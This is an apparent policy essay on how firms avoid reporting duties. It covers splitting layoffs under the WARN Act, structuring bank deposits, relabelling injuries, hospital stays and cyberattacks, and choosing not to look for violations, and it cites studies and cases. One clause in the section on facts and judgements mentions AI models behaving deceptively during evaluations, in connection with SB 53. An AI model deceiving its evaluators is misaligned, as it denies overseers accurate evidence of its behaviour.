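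Splitting a larger layoff at the same site no longer saves money. To dismiss 140 people this way, the employer needs three rounds (say 49, 49 and 42), each 91 days after the last. This costs about 12,100 days' pay, compared with 8,400 for giving everyone notice. An employer that plans two months ahead can also serve notice while it still needs the work, so notice costs it very little. On these figures, splitting would appeal mainly to employers that are in a hurry and want to dismiss between 50 and 98 people. The range is wider at bigger sites, where the percentage condition lets each round be larger.

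### Where a remote worker's site is

The Act does not define "single site of employment", and the Labor Department wrote its 1989 definition with buildings in mind. Two warehouses can be one site if they are reasonably close, have the same purpose and share staff and equipment. Workers who travel or whose main duties are away from the employer's regular sites, such as bus drivers and salespeople, are counted at the site where they are based, from which their work is assigned or to which they report.

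Courts disagree about whether this last provision covers people who work from home. If it does, 60 remote employees who report to a Nashville office all count as working there, and dismissing them can be a mass layoff. Otherwise, each employee may count as a separate site, and the employer could dismiss any number of them without notice.

*Dargon v. Xtend Healthcare*, which a federal court in Tennessee decided in March 2026, concerned a call centre whose staff all worked from home in several states. The judge dismissed the claim, holding that the provision applies only to workers who travel. McDermott's *A possible shift in the WARN winds?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists earlier decisions on each side but no appeals court ruling since the pandemic. According to Troutman's *Avoiding Costly WARN Act Missteps in an Era of Economic Uncertainty* (2026), the Labor Department is considering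 a revision that would count remote workers with others who report to the same central location.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 5761, would go further by counting remote workers and dropping the percentage condition, as Proskauer's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN* explains. Employers would have to give notice when 10 people at one site lost their jobs within 90 days, or when 250 did across the whole company. The company-wide test would cover the retailer with 200 small shops and make the location of remote staff irrelevant in large layoffs.

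### Whether the Act increased notice

Early research suggested that employers had largely ignored the Act. In 1994 the economists John Addison and McKinley Blackburn used a government survey of people who had lost jobs. The share who reported getting written notice at least 30 days ahead did not rise between 1989 and 1991, the first three years of the Act. Many layoffs fell outside the Act in any case. Addison and Blackburn thought that employers might be unaware of the law, defying it, or arranging layoffs to escape it, but they found no strong evidence for any one of these explanations.

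*Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study by Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski (2024), used data from the same survey through 2021, with about 45,000 displaced workers. The share with lengthy written notice rose from about 9% in 1990–1991 to about 20% in 1992–1993, then stayed near that level. Addison and Blackburn's data ended just before the increase.

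The three economists suggest that employers needed time to learn about the Act and take it seriously. A third of the employers that Congress's audit office surveyed were unaware of the Act or unclear about it, and workers filed few lawsuits before 1991. This explanation is reasonable, and the increase occurred in every region, as one would expect from a federal law. But there are no states unaffected by the law to compare with, so another nationwide change in 1992 could also have contributed.

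State laws provide such a comparison, because some states have passed their own versions of the Act, often with lower thresholds. The threshold is 75 workers in California and Illinois, 50 in New York and 25 in Iowa. Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, studied seven states that passed such laws between 2003 and 2019. They used survey answers from 17,086 people who lost jobs between 1993 and 2019, and compared the change in notice after a state passed its law with the change in states that had none. A state law raised the share of displaced workers with lengthy notice by about 4.1 percentage points, compared with an earlier share of 29.2% in the adopting states.

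| Feature of the state law | Rise in lengthy notice where present | Rise where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Covers some firms with fewer than 75 employees | 6.8 points | 3.4 points (not significant) |
| Drops the one-third condition | 2.9 points | 0.7 points (not significant) |
| Lets workers sue | 2.3 points (not significant) | 8.1 points |

The first two rows suggest that wider coverage leads to more notice, but the evidence is weak. The comparison covers only seven states, and two of them, Iowa and Vermont, both have low size thresholds and drop the one-third condition, so the effects of the two features are hard to separate. Iowa and Vermont may also explain the odd third row. They are two of the three states whose laws Malik and Rabier classify as giving workers no right to sue, and they may have more notice because their laws cover more layoffs.

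Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski had found no clear increase in three large states that widened coverage. The two results are compatible, because an effect of four points would be hard to see in a graph for a single state, where the survey has few respondents. Malik and Rabier also left out most layoffs that a state's law was unlikely to cover, which should make the measured effect larger. Extending the notice period had a much more visible effect. When New York raised it from 60 days to 90 in 2009, the median notice in employers' filings rose from close to 60 days to close to 90, but it did not in Illinois, which kept the 60-day period.

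Notice seems to help the workers who get it. Malik and Rabier estimate that lengthy notice lowers the chance of a spell without work by about five percentage points. A more conventional version of their method gave a reduction of 72 points or more, which they rightly call implausible, so the smaller estimate also deserves some caution.

### How much splitting there is

The Act reaches only a small share of job losses. *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes* (Fallick, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a set of preliminary findings, estimates that notices cover about 1.5% of all private-sector layoffs and discharges. This low figure can mostly be explained without evasion, though it is sometimes taken as a sign that evasion is widespread. The total includes people dismissed one at a time, and 35% to 40% of employees work for firms with fewer than 100 people. Many others lose their jobs in cuts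 that are too small or too scattered to qualify.

If employers deliberately split layoffs, the layoffs would bunch just under 50 people. No published study appears to have tested for this under the WARN Act. Researchers can't detect it from the notices alone, because an employer that dismisses 49 people doesn't have to file one. They would need payroll records that show how many people left each site and when. Fallick, Foote and colleagues have matched notices to such records and plan to compare workers on either side of the Act's thresholds. They will have to check for bunching first, because the comparison would be misleading if employers chose which side to be on.

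The nearest evidence comes from Canada. According to the law firm Blakes, a mass termination occurs in Ontario when an employer dismisses 50 or more people within four weeks. The employer then owes them eight weeks' notice, which rises to 12 weeks when the number reaches 200. Research on the economist Jacob R. Morris's website finds about 30% more layoffs than expected just below 200. Employers have a strong incentive to stay below that number, because the 200th dismissal entitles all 200 workers to another four weeks' notice, or 800 extra weeks in total, which the employer can avoid by keeping one person on.

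The Upjohn Institute grant summary *Strategic Firm Behavior and Worker Outcomes under Advance Notice Regulations* reports similar preliminary evidence from Canada, though it may describe the same project. The Ontario result shows that some employers adjust the size of a layoff when the cost of notice jumps. It doesn't show how many do so at 50 workers in the United States, where the notice period, the one-third condition and enforcement are different, or whether the workers left out of a layoff kept their jobs or lost them a month later.

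Lawyers discuss the tactic openly. John Hyde, an employment lawyer in Toronto, tells Canadian employers that they may choose to delay or speed up some terminations to stay under the threshold. Troutman is more cautious, warning American employers who plan several rounds of layoffs to take the 90-day rule into account early. Such advice shows that employers know about the option, but not that many of them use it.

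Companies also often lay people off in several rounds for ordinary reasons. Birinci, Park and See (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement*, used Canadian records of why each worker left and found that mass layoffs are drawn out, with workers leaving at different times and for different reasons. A company that dismisses 45 people in March and 45 in July may have hoped that sales would recover.

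Some employers even give notice they may not owe. Fallick, Foote and colleagues found that many notices are not followed by the job losses they announce. This may be partly because managers give notice as a precaution when they are unsure whether they will reach 50 job losses. The Labor Department encourages this by telling employers to weigh notice against the cost of a lawsuit.

### Paying instead of giving notice

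An employer that wants people to leave today can pay them for 60 days instead of giving them notice. The Act reduces what an employer owes by any wages it pays for the period of the violation and by any unconditional payment that it had no legal obligation to make. If the employer pays 60 days' wages and benefits in full, a worker has nothing left to sue for. The employer could also face a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to notify the local government, but it avoids this penalty if it pays the workers what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff.

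An employer that does this still violates the notice requirement, but it pays a known amount for doing so, and no court can order it to keep the site open. Some employers get much the same result without a violation by giving proper notice, telling people to stop coming to work, and keeping them on the payroll until the 60 days are over.

Pay in lieu is far better for workers than a layoff that the employer has split to avoid the Act, because they receive two months' money and can search for work full time. They lose the chance to apply for jobs while still employed, and some recruiters prefer applicants who have a job. It is still unclear whether notice helps mainly through the information or through the money, and Fallick, Foote and colleagues list this question for future work.

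When a firm avoids giving notice, the state loses the 60 days it would have had to prepare retraining and job-search help. Forecasters also lose an early signal of job losses. Krolikowski and Lunsford (2024), in *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, found that the number of workers covered by notices rises before claims for unemployment benefits do.

The same provisions make the Act weak against employers that ignore it. An employer pays nothing if nobody sues, and if a court finds it in breach, it owes roughly the wages it would have paid had it complied, plus its own legal costs and perhaps the workers'. If workers sue in only half of all cases, ignoring the Act costs about half as much on average as paying wages for the notice period.

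Closer checking would not be difficult. In the early 1990s Congress's audit office used clusters of unemployment claims to identify mass layoffs, then checked whether each employer had filed a notice. State agencies hold both sets of records, so they could do this routinely and tell the affected workers. This would provide the second source of information that the Act lacks, and workers dismissed in March would learn about the May round of layoffs.

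### Making splitting an offence

American banking law treats splitting much more severely. A bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury, and it must add together transactions it knows one person made on the same day. A customer could avoid the report by spreading the cash over several days. In 1986 Congress therefore made it a crime to "structure" transactions, which means breaking them up to avoid the report. Structuring is a crime even if the money was obtained legally, and the usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

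The Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) involved the conduct Congress had in mind. Waldemar Ratzlaf took $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay a gambling debt. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he bought cashier's cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000. The Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months, so prosecutors now need to prove only that a person knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it.

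Because the offence depends on purpose, waiting longer between deposits is no protection. An employer can escape the WARN Act's aggregation rule by letting 91 days pass, but $9,000 deposits made a month apart can still be structuring. Prosecutors can also use the offence against people they can't charge for other conduct. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House, went to prison in 2016 for structuring the withdrawals he used to pay a man to keep quiet about sexual abuse. It was too late to charge Hastert with the abuse.

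A pattern of deposits doesn't show why someone made them. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized more than $35,000 from the bank account of Terry Dehko, a Michigan grocer who regularly deposited less than $10,000. His insurance covered cash thefts only up to $10,000, so he had good reason not to keep more in the shop. Civil forfeiture law let the government take the money without charging him with a crime, and he had to go to court to get it back.

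In *Seize First, Question Later* (2015), the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represented Dehko and other owners, counted more than 2,500 cases between 2005 and 2012 in which the IRS seized money for suspected structuring, totaling over $242 million. At least a third involved no suspicion beyond a series of transactions under $10,000. The institute was campaigning against the practice, but the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reached a similar view in 2017, finding that the money had come from legal sources in 91% of the investigations it sampled. Since 2019, the IRS may seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

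Most of the harm came from how the government enforced the offence. Agents could infer a purpose from bank records and seize the money before the owner could contest it. The WARN Act also puts the burden of proof on the party that seems to have split something up, but an employer keeps its money until a court has heard its explanation. If the employer loses, it owes only what its workers would have received in the first place.

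Making it a crime to split layoffs to avoid notice duties would close the gap that opens after 90 days. But it would also expose employers to prosecution for the drawn-out layoffs that Birinci and colleagues found to be normal, and intent would be as hard to prove as it was for bank deposits. The case for a criminal penalty is weak because nobody has yet measured how much deliberate splitting the WARN Act causes. A longer aggregation period, or the company-wide count in H.R. 5761, would make splitting less worthwhile without requiring proof of motive.

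## Relabelling events so that they fall outside the definition

Relabelling, unlike splitting, starts after the event. People in the firm know about it, but someone still has to classify it as first aid or medical treatment, a hospital admission or a night under observation, a serious cyberattack or a minor one. The risk of relabelling arises when that person has a stake in the answer.

The label a firm chooses is usually at least arguable, though it can be plainly false. It can even be accurate if the firm arranges the facts to fit it. For example, if a factory nurse uses adhesive strips to close a cut that needs stitches, the firm can correctly record the treatment as first aid, even though the worker received worse care.

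### First aid or medical treatment

Many US employers must keep a log of work injuries, which determines the injury rate that regulators and customers see. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *General recording criteria*, they must log an injury if it results in death, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted work, a transfer to another job, or "medical treatment beyond first aid".

The rule defines first aid with a closed list, so employers can't decide for themselves what counts. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *OSHA recordkeeping* reproduces the list for employers. It includes massage, removing a splinter with tweezers, draining a blister and drinking fluids for heat stress, but not physical therapy, which is medical treatment. The legal news site JD Supra reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency,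 reminded employers in a 2024 memo that any treatment not on the list is medical treatment. A listed treatment remains first aid even if a physician gives it.

New products still raise questions about what counts as medical treatment, and OSHA publishes its answers. It ruled in 2004 that closing a wound with glue is medical treatment. According to OSHA's *Standard Interpretations*, applying kinesiology tape, the stretchy tape that athletes wear, is not. Each ruling settles the question for every other employer, so employers have less and less room to dispute the definition's wording.

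But the list classifies treatments rather than injuries, and an employer can influence the treatment. In 2009 Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that employers or workers had pressured more than a third of the occupational health practitioners it surveyed to give too little treatment, so that the injury wouldn't have to be recorded. This is good evidence that the practice is not rare, but it doesn't show how many injuries went unrecorded as a result.

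Few people check the logs. According to the trade magazine Reliable Plant, the GAO found that OSHA did not audit the records of worksites in eight high-hazard industries, because it had not updated its industry codes since 2002, and that many workers had left before inspectors could interview them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also did not verify the injury figures it collects from employers. BLS says researchers have since matched its survey data with workers' compensation records. Matching can show that a case is missing, but not whether the employer relabelled it or never wrote it down.

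### Injuries in another employer's log

An employer can also accept that an injury is recordable but claim that another employer is responsible for recording it. An agency worker has two employers, the staffing agency that pays their wages and the host firm where they work. Whichever supervises the worker day to day must record the injury, and that is usually the host. Construction & Demolition Recycling's *OSHA recordkeeping bulletin protects temporary workers* reports that OSHA issued guidance on this point as part of a wider effort to protect temporary workers.

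Suppose a warehouse has 100 full-time workers, 20 of them from an agency. In one year it has six recordable injuries, two of them among the agency staff, so its injury rate is 6 per 100 workers. If the manager leaves out the agency staff, the warehouse reports four injuries among 80 workers, a rate of 5. If the manager counts their hours but not their injuries, the reported rate falls to 4.

Agency workers probably suffer more injuries than their numbers would suggest. ISHN's *Injury among temporary and permanent workers in Ohio* describes research on private employers in the state from 2001 to 2013, in which agency workers had higher injury rates than permanent employees doing comparable work. Those who got hurt were younger and newer to the job. Inexperience may explain much of the gap, and the Ohio figures are not evidence that firms hire through agencies to keep injuries out of their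 logs.

### Readmitted or under observation

Researchers have studied relabelling most closely in American hospitals. Since October 2012, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has cut its payments to hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days. The penalties first covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. They could reach 1% of a hospital's base Medicare payments, and later 3%.

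A return counts only if the hospital bills both stays as inpatient admissions. It can instead bill a stay as observation, which Medicare treats as outpatient care. According to *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, observation patients often lie in ordinary wards and their care looks the same as an inpatient's, although the name suggests a few hours near the emergency department while doctors decide whether to admit someone. But an observation stay doesn't entitle patients to Medicare cover for a nursing facility afterwards.

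A hospital could put a returning patient in the same bed, under the same doctors, and avoid a readmission by recording the stay as observation. Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, looked for this practice in the records of 3,387 hospitals. Between 2007 and 2015, the readmission rate for the penalised conditions fell from 21.5% to 17.8%, while the share of patients who came back for observation rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. They concluded that the rise in observation stays did not account for the fall in readmissions.

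Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues were unconvinced. In *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2016), a letter to the journal, they pointed out that readmissions had fallen by 3.7 percentage points while observation stays had risen by 2.1. If every additional observation stay had replaced a readmission, relabelling would explain more than half of the fall in readmissions.

The programme probably did not cause hospitals to relabel many returning patients as observation stays. Observation stays were already rising by 0.020 percentage points a month before Congress created the programme in March 2010, and they rose by 0.025 points a month afterwards. Over the 30 months before penalties began, the faster rise added about 0.15 points, while readmissions fell by about 3 points. Readmissions also fell no more at hospitals where observation stays grew most than at other hospitals. But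 if hospitals had been relabelling patients for some other reason since before 2010, readmission rates would still have looked better than they were.

Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, examined this second possibility using 8.9 million hospital stays. They compared the period before the programme with the period after penalties began, and recalculated the readmission rate with observation stays included.

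| How observation stays count | Fall for penalised conditions | Fall for other conditions | Extra fall for penalised conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.48 points | 1.13 points | 0.35 points |
| As returns only | 0.72 points | 0.42 points | 0.31 points |
| As returns and as first stays | 0.66 points | 0.76 points | None |

Including observation stays removes more than half of the improvement. The extra improvement in the penalised conditions, which is the usual evidence that the programme worked, disappears only when observation stays count as first stays as well as returns. Zuckerman and colleagues had looked only at what happened after an inpatient admission, so they left out patients whose first stay was for observation, along with those patients' returns. This omission had become large by the end of the period, when observation made up 21.3% of stays for the non-penalised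 conditions, up from 14.1%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zuckerman and colleagues asked whether the penalties led hospitals to relabel returning patients, while Sabbatini and colleagues asked how much the growth of observation, whatever its cause, had distorted the readmission rate. Several of the same researchers then examined the cause in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023). They found that observation rose by 1.8 percentage points for the penalised conditions and by 1.7 for similar conditions without penalties.

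They suspect that Medicare's auditors contributed more to the growth in observation stays than the readmission penalties did. Contractors were searching for short inpatient stays that hospitals should have billed as observation, and in 2013 they identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments. Readmission penalties came to $521 million in 2022. Wright and colleagues add that billing a stay as observation can cost a hospital over 75% of the payment, so it would be an expensive way to avoid penalties that averaged $217,000 per hospital in 2018. A hospital near the penalty line, though, would care more about the cost of one more readmission than about that average. Still, the audits explain why observation grew for all kinds of patients, which the penalties do not.

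The 30-day limit allows a sharper test. A heart-failure patient who returns on day 29 can count against the hospital, while a medically similar patient who returns on day 31 can't. *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Albritton, Belnap and Savitz, 2018) compared such patients. It found no sign overall that hospitals used observation to avoid the penalties, but at hospitals that had escaped penalties, observation was 5.4% more common just before the limit than just after it. A few hospitals may well have avoided penalties by relabelling, but most of the growth in observation has another cause.

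Medicare is extending the programme. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of rules from the agency that runs Medicare, says that readmissions after sepsis will count towards the penalties from fiscal year 2030. The same rules update a separate measure, "excess days in acute care", which adds up the days that patients spend back in hospital. It includes days under observation, so labelling a returning patient as under observation does little to change the total. But hospitals only have to report this measure, and the readmission penalties do not depend on it.

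### Material or immaterial cyberattacks

American companies with publicly traded shares have to make a much less precise judgement after a cyberattack. In 2023 their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, the public notice that companies file after important events. It requires companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The attack itself does not start the deadline, but the company must decide without unreasonable delay.

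No fixed amount of money or number of stolen records determines whether a cyberattack is material. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024), who then ran the SEC division that oversees company filings, told companies to weigh the effects on their reputation, customers and competitiveness, as well as the chance of lawsuits. An attack can be material before anyone knows what it will cost. These factors make it harder for a company to dismiss an attack as cheap to repair, but they also give it more to weigh in its own favour.

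At first, companies disclosed more than the rule required. According to Privacy Security Academy's *Cybersecurity Preparedness in Light of the SEC Cybersecurity Rules* (2024), many filed under Item 1.05 before deciding whether an incident was material. Gerding worried that investors would mistake minor incidents for serious ones, so in May 2024 he asked companies to disclose immaterial or undecided incidents under a different heading, such as Item 8.01, "Other Events". Most companies then did so. In the two years after his statement, a tracker by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton counted 29 filings under Item 1.05 and 50 under the voluntary route, according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*.

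These figures are poor evidence of evasion. SEC staff had recommended the voluntary route, and a company that wanted to hide an attack would not have filed. The voluntary route does let a company announce an attack without ever calling it material. Gerding noted that such a company must still decide whether the attack is material, and must file again under Item 1.05 if it decides that it is. But investors don't see how the company reached its decision. To find relabelling, a researcher would have to check how many of the 50 incidents turned out to be serious, and would still miss any attack that a company judged immaterial and never mentioned.

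Companies have reasons to avoid calling an incident "material". Erez Liebermann, a Debevoise partner and former SEC enforcement official, told American Banker that a filing can give an extortionist more leverage, because it confirms that the stolen data or the outage is material. His clients include companies that face these decisions, and his firm helped prepare a letter urging the rule's repeal.

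The SEC has punished companies for playing down attacks, though not yet in a way that clarifies the material test. It announced settlements with four technology companies breached by the hackers behind the SolarWinds attack, in which customers installed a compromised version of SolarWinds' network software (announcement reproduced in Dissent, 2024, *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*). Unisys agreed to pay $4 million, and Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast about $1 million each. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* explains that Unisys and Check Point had described hacking as a general or hypothetical risk when they knew it had happened to them. Avaya and Mimecast had admitted to a breach but left out details that the SEC considered important.

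The breaches predated Item 1.05, so the SEC relied on older rules against misleading investors. Two of its commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the charges rested on immaterial details, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*. If commissioners can't agree on what was material after a long investigation, a company deciding within days or weeks can defend a wide range of answers.

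Item 1.05 was still in force in June 2026, but it may not last. In May 2025, five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to repeal it. In April 2026 they asked again for repeal or a much narrower rule, according to the legal blog freewritings.law. They argue that public filings help attackers and that confidential reports to bank regulators are enough. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told American Banker that the rule doesn't require companies to disclose technical details an attacker could use. The SEC's chairman is reviewing company disclosure rules, and Peirce, who voted against Item 1.05, is now in the commission's majority.

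### Facts, judgements and who decides

Lawmakers can define events by plain facts, such as a death, an amputation or a night in hospital, instead of by tests of intent, materiality, causation or context, but even these definitions leave some room for interpretation. OSHA does something like this for the worst injuries. Besides keeping the log, an employer must report a work-related death to the agency within eight hours, and an amputation or inpatient hospitalisation within 24.

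| Test | Who usually decides first | Where it can bend |
|---|---|---|
| Death | A doctor or coroner | Whether work caused it |
| Amputation | The treating doctor | A lost fingertip counts, but torn-away tissue may not |
| Inpatient hospitalisation | The hospital | A patient can spend the night on a ward without being an inpatient |
| Treatment beyond first aid | Whoever treats the worker, sometimes at the employer's clinic | The choice of treatment |
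| Materiality | The company | Almost every part of the judgement |

Overnight admission is the weakest of the supposedly objective triggers, because the hospital chooses whether to label an overnight stay an admission. OSHA's reporting duty has the same gap, since it requires a formal inpatient admission and excludes stays for observation or testing only. An employer may therefore owe no report on a worker who spent the night on a ward, even if neither the employer nor the hospital was trying to avoid one.

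The objectivity of a definition seems to matter less than whether the party with something to lose controls whether an event meets it. The first-aid list is about as precise as a definition can be, but employers can still get around it by influencing which treatment a worker receives. An observation stay is easy to verify from a bill, but the hospital that faces the penalty writes the bill. Death is harder to relabel, largely because people outside the firm record it. This is mostly an inference from how the definitions work, since none of the research on these three cases measured how often anyone mislabels a death or an amputation.

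A test that relies on judgement can also be harder for a firm to manipulate if someone else applies it. Medicare doesn't penalise hospitals for planned readmissions, such as a return for chemotherapy. Whether a readmission was planned is a question of intent, but Medicare decides it by running an algorithm on the diagnosis and procedure codes in the bill, without asking what the hospital intended. Employers must report any fatal heart attack at work to OSHA, whether or not they think work caused it, and OSHA's local office then decides whether to investigate. It is harder for an outsider to apply a test that depends on context only the firm observed, as with SB 53's exclusion of some deceptive behaviour by AI models during evaluations.

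Another remedy is to count a broader event, so that the disputed label no longer matters. Sabbatini and colleagues did this by counting every return to a hospital bed, whatever the hospital called it. The drawback is more reports about minor events. An employer that had to log every cut would gain nothing by withholding stitches, but it would also have to log cuts that needed only a sticking plaster.

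## Failing to report, and failing to look

A firm that relabels an injury usually leaves a record an auditor could question. If the firm tells the regulator nothing, or never finds out that anything happened, the auditor has much less to question.

### When reporting is the cheaper choice

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard economic model of a firm's choice whether to report an event. Let r be the cost of reporting, p the chance that the regulator discovers an unreported event, and s what the firm then has to pay. The firm reports if r is no more than p × s.

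In 2015, the first year of a broader federal duty to report severe injuries, OSHA inspected about a third of the cases that employers reported, according to *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (Michaels, 2016), written by the agency's head at the time. If an inspection costs an employer $6,000 in fines and lost time, a report would cost $2,000 on average. Assume that an employer who stays silent and gets caught pays for an inspection plus a penalty for not reporting.

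| Penalty for not reporting | Total cost if OSHA finds out | Chance of discovery above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (standard in 2015) | $7,000 | 29% |
| $2,800 (average initial penalty, 2015 to April 2017) | $8,800 | 23% |
| $5,000 (standard from March 2016) | $11,000 | 18% |
| $70,000 (one employer's penalty for wilful silence) | $76,000 | 3% |

The standard and average penalties come from a 2018 audit by the Department of Labor's inspector general, *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program*. The $70,000 penalty is from Michaels.

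Kaplow and Shavell argue that society gains from reports because the regulator no longer has to check the firms that own up. If the penalty for a firm that reports equals p × s, the expected penalty for staying silent, firms have as much reason to avoid causing harm as they did before. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms have caused harm and the regulator checks one firm in ten. Without reports, it makes 100 checks. If the 200 come forward, it checks a tenth of the other 800, which is 80 checks, and saves 20. It still has to check some firms, because otherwise none would have a reason to come forward.

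### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Kaplow and Shavell assume that the firm already knows about the harm. Often the firm would have to look for it first, and looking can hurt the firm in ways unrelated to the price of the search.

In the injury example, suppose OSHA has a 10% chance of discovering an injury that managers know about, since their emails and records mention it, and a 5% chance otherwise. Suppose also that an employer can be penalized for not reporting an injury only if it knew about it. An employer that doesn't know faces an average cost of $300 (5% of the $6,000 cost of an inspection). If the penalty is $1,000, an employer that knows will not report, at an average cost of $700, so ignorance would save it $400. If the penalty is $70,000, it will report, at a cost of $2,000, so ignorance would save it $1,700. The larger penalty makes employers report the injuries they know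 about, but it also makes knowing more expensive, and some employers may respond by detecting fewer injuries.

Raising the penalty above $70,000 would not increase the $1,700, because an employer that reports never pays the penalty. Making reports cheaper would reduce the $1,700. An employer also benefits from learning how a worker was hurt, because it can then prevent the next accident. Almost any employer would notice that a worker had lost a finger, so not looking is a more practical strategy for slow leaks, network intrusions and other events that go unnoticed unless someone searches for them.

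A company that looks for violations can face fines for what it finds. During an expensive review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. It told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) write in *Environmental Self-Auditing* that the state would never have known about the violations without the company's review.

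They argue that ordinary fines make firms investigate too little, because an investigation leaves documents and witnesses that help the regulator. In one of their examples, the regulator has a 30% chance of detecting a harm if the firm has investigated it and 15% if it hasn't. We can apply those figures to a factory that has an even chance of having a leak. The leak would do $100,000 of harm, a check costs $5,000 and a repair costs $60,000. To make a firm that finds a leak take the full harm into account, the regulator sets the fine at about $333,000, which averages $100,000 at a 30% chance of detection.

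If the firm checks, it expects to pay $35,000, which is $5,000 for the check plus an even chance of a $60,000 repair. If it doesn't check, it expects to pay $25,000, because there is an even chance of a leak and, if there is one, only a 15% chance of the fine. So the firm doesn't check, although on average $35,000 of checking and repairs would have prevented $50,000 in harm. Checking is even less attractive when a leak would cost more to repair than the harm it does, since checking then only doubles the expected fine.

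Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution is to fine a firm more if it has not investigated. In the example, a fine of about $667,000 for firms that never checked would make not checking cost $50,000 on average, so the firm would check. This is the opposite of laws that punish a firm more if it knew about a violation.

A regulator can rarely tell whether a firm has investigated, so they suggest using how the regulator detected the violation as a clue. Suppose 70% of the firms caught after investigating are caught with a revealing internal document, compared with 20% of those that never investigated. A fine of one and a third times the harm when there is such a document, and eight times the harm when there isn't, makes the average fine equal to the harm in both cases. (The published example gives the first fine as one-third of the harm, but that figure doesn't produce equal averages.) However,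 a regulator would need good estimates of all these probabilities, and a firm might produce documents just to qualify for the lower fine.

A duty to disclose can discourage research even where the firm pays nothing for the harm itself. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) show that compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of what firms already know, but that firms learn more about their products when they can withhold unfavorable findings. Voluntary disclosure could therefore leave society better off. In an earlier version of the study, however, they find that the two rules are equivalent under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm whether or not it was careless, because the firm then has no reason to care whether it reveals the risk.

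There is much less evidence on how often firms avoid looking. Pfaff and Sanchirico rely on statements by companies and their lawyers, who wanted legal protection for internal audits and so had a reason to exaggerate the problem. Workplace injuries provide some indirect evidence, because managers often learn of an injury only if the worker reports it. When OSHA investigated poor injury records between 2009 and 2012, the workers it interviewed named fear of reprisal and employers' disciplinary programmes as the main causes, according to the Department of Labor OIG. Michaels mentions employers that offered prizes for not reporting injuries. Such prizes keep managers uninformed, though an employer may have introduced them to make workers more careful.

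### Estimating the events that nobody reported

Researchers estimate how many reports are missing by comparing two lists of the same kind of event. Suppose employers file 400 injury reports, hospitals record 500 cases, and 200 cases are on both lists. Employers reported 200 of the 500 hospital cases, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all cases, their 400 reports are 40% of a total of about 1,000, and 60% of injuries went unreported. The two lists contain 700 different cases, so about 300 are on neither.

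The estimated total is the number of cases on the first list times the number on the second, divided by the number that appear on both. This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Serious injuries often violate this assumption because they are more likely to appear on both lists.

| | Actual cases | Employer reports | Hospital records | On both lists |
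|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 500 | 300 | 400 | 240 |
| Minor | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 1,500 | 400 | 500 | 250 |

From the totals, a researcher would estimate 800 cases (400 × 500 ÷ 250), when there were 1,500. The unreported share would seem to be 50% instead of 73%. The estimate is too low when the same cases tend to appear on both lists, and too high when being on one list makes a case less likely to be on the other. It is also too high if researchers miss matches, for example because a clerk misspelled a name.

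In this table the formula gives the right answer when applied to serious and minor cases separately, so one remedy is to make separate estimates for different kinds of case. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* makes separate estimates by severity, occupation and type of employment, and also adjusts for age, sex and country of birth. Its two lists held 82,949 distinct injuries, and the researchers estimated that about 13,500 more were on neither. The missing share was 50% higher among workers in precarious jobs than among those in standard jobs.

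Norwegian researchers tested the method on work deaths in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*. Their estimates from two lists did not differ significantly from the number of deaths they found by searching four registers. This is encouraging, but a death is much harder to leave off an official list than an injury, and even a search of four registers could have missed some deaths.

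### Severe injuries at work

Until 2015, US employers had to report hospitalised workers to OSHA only if a single incident hospitalised at least three. The current rule has no such minimum. According to Business Insurance, employers filed 10,388 reports in the rule's first year, fewer than the 12,000 OSHA had projected.

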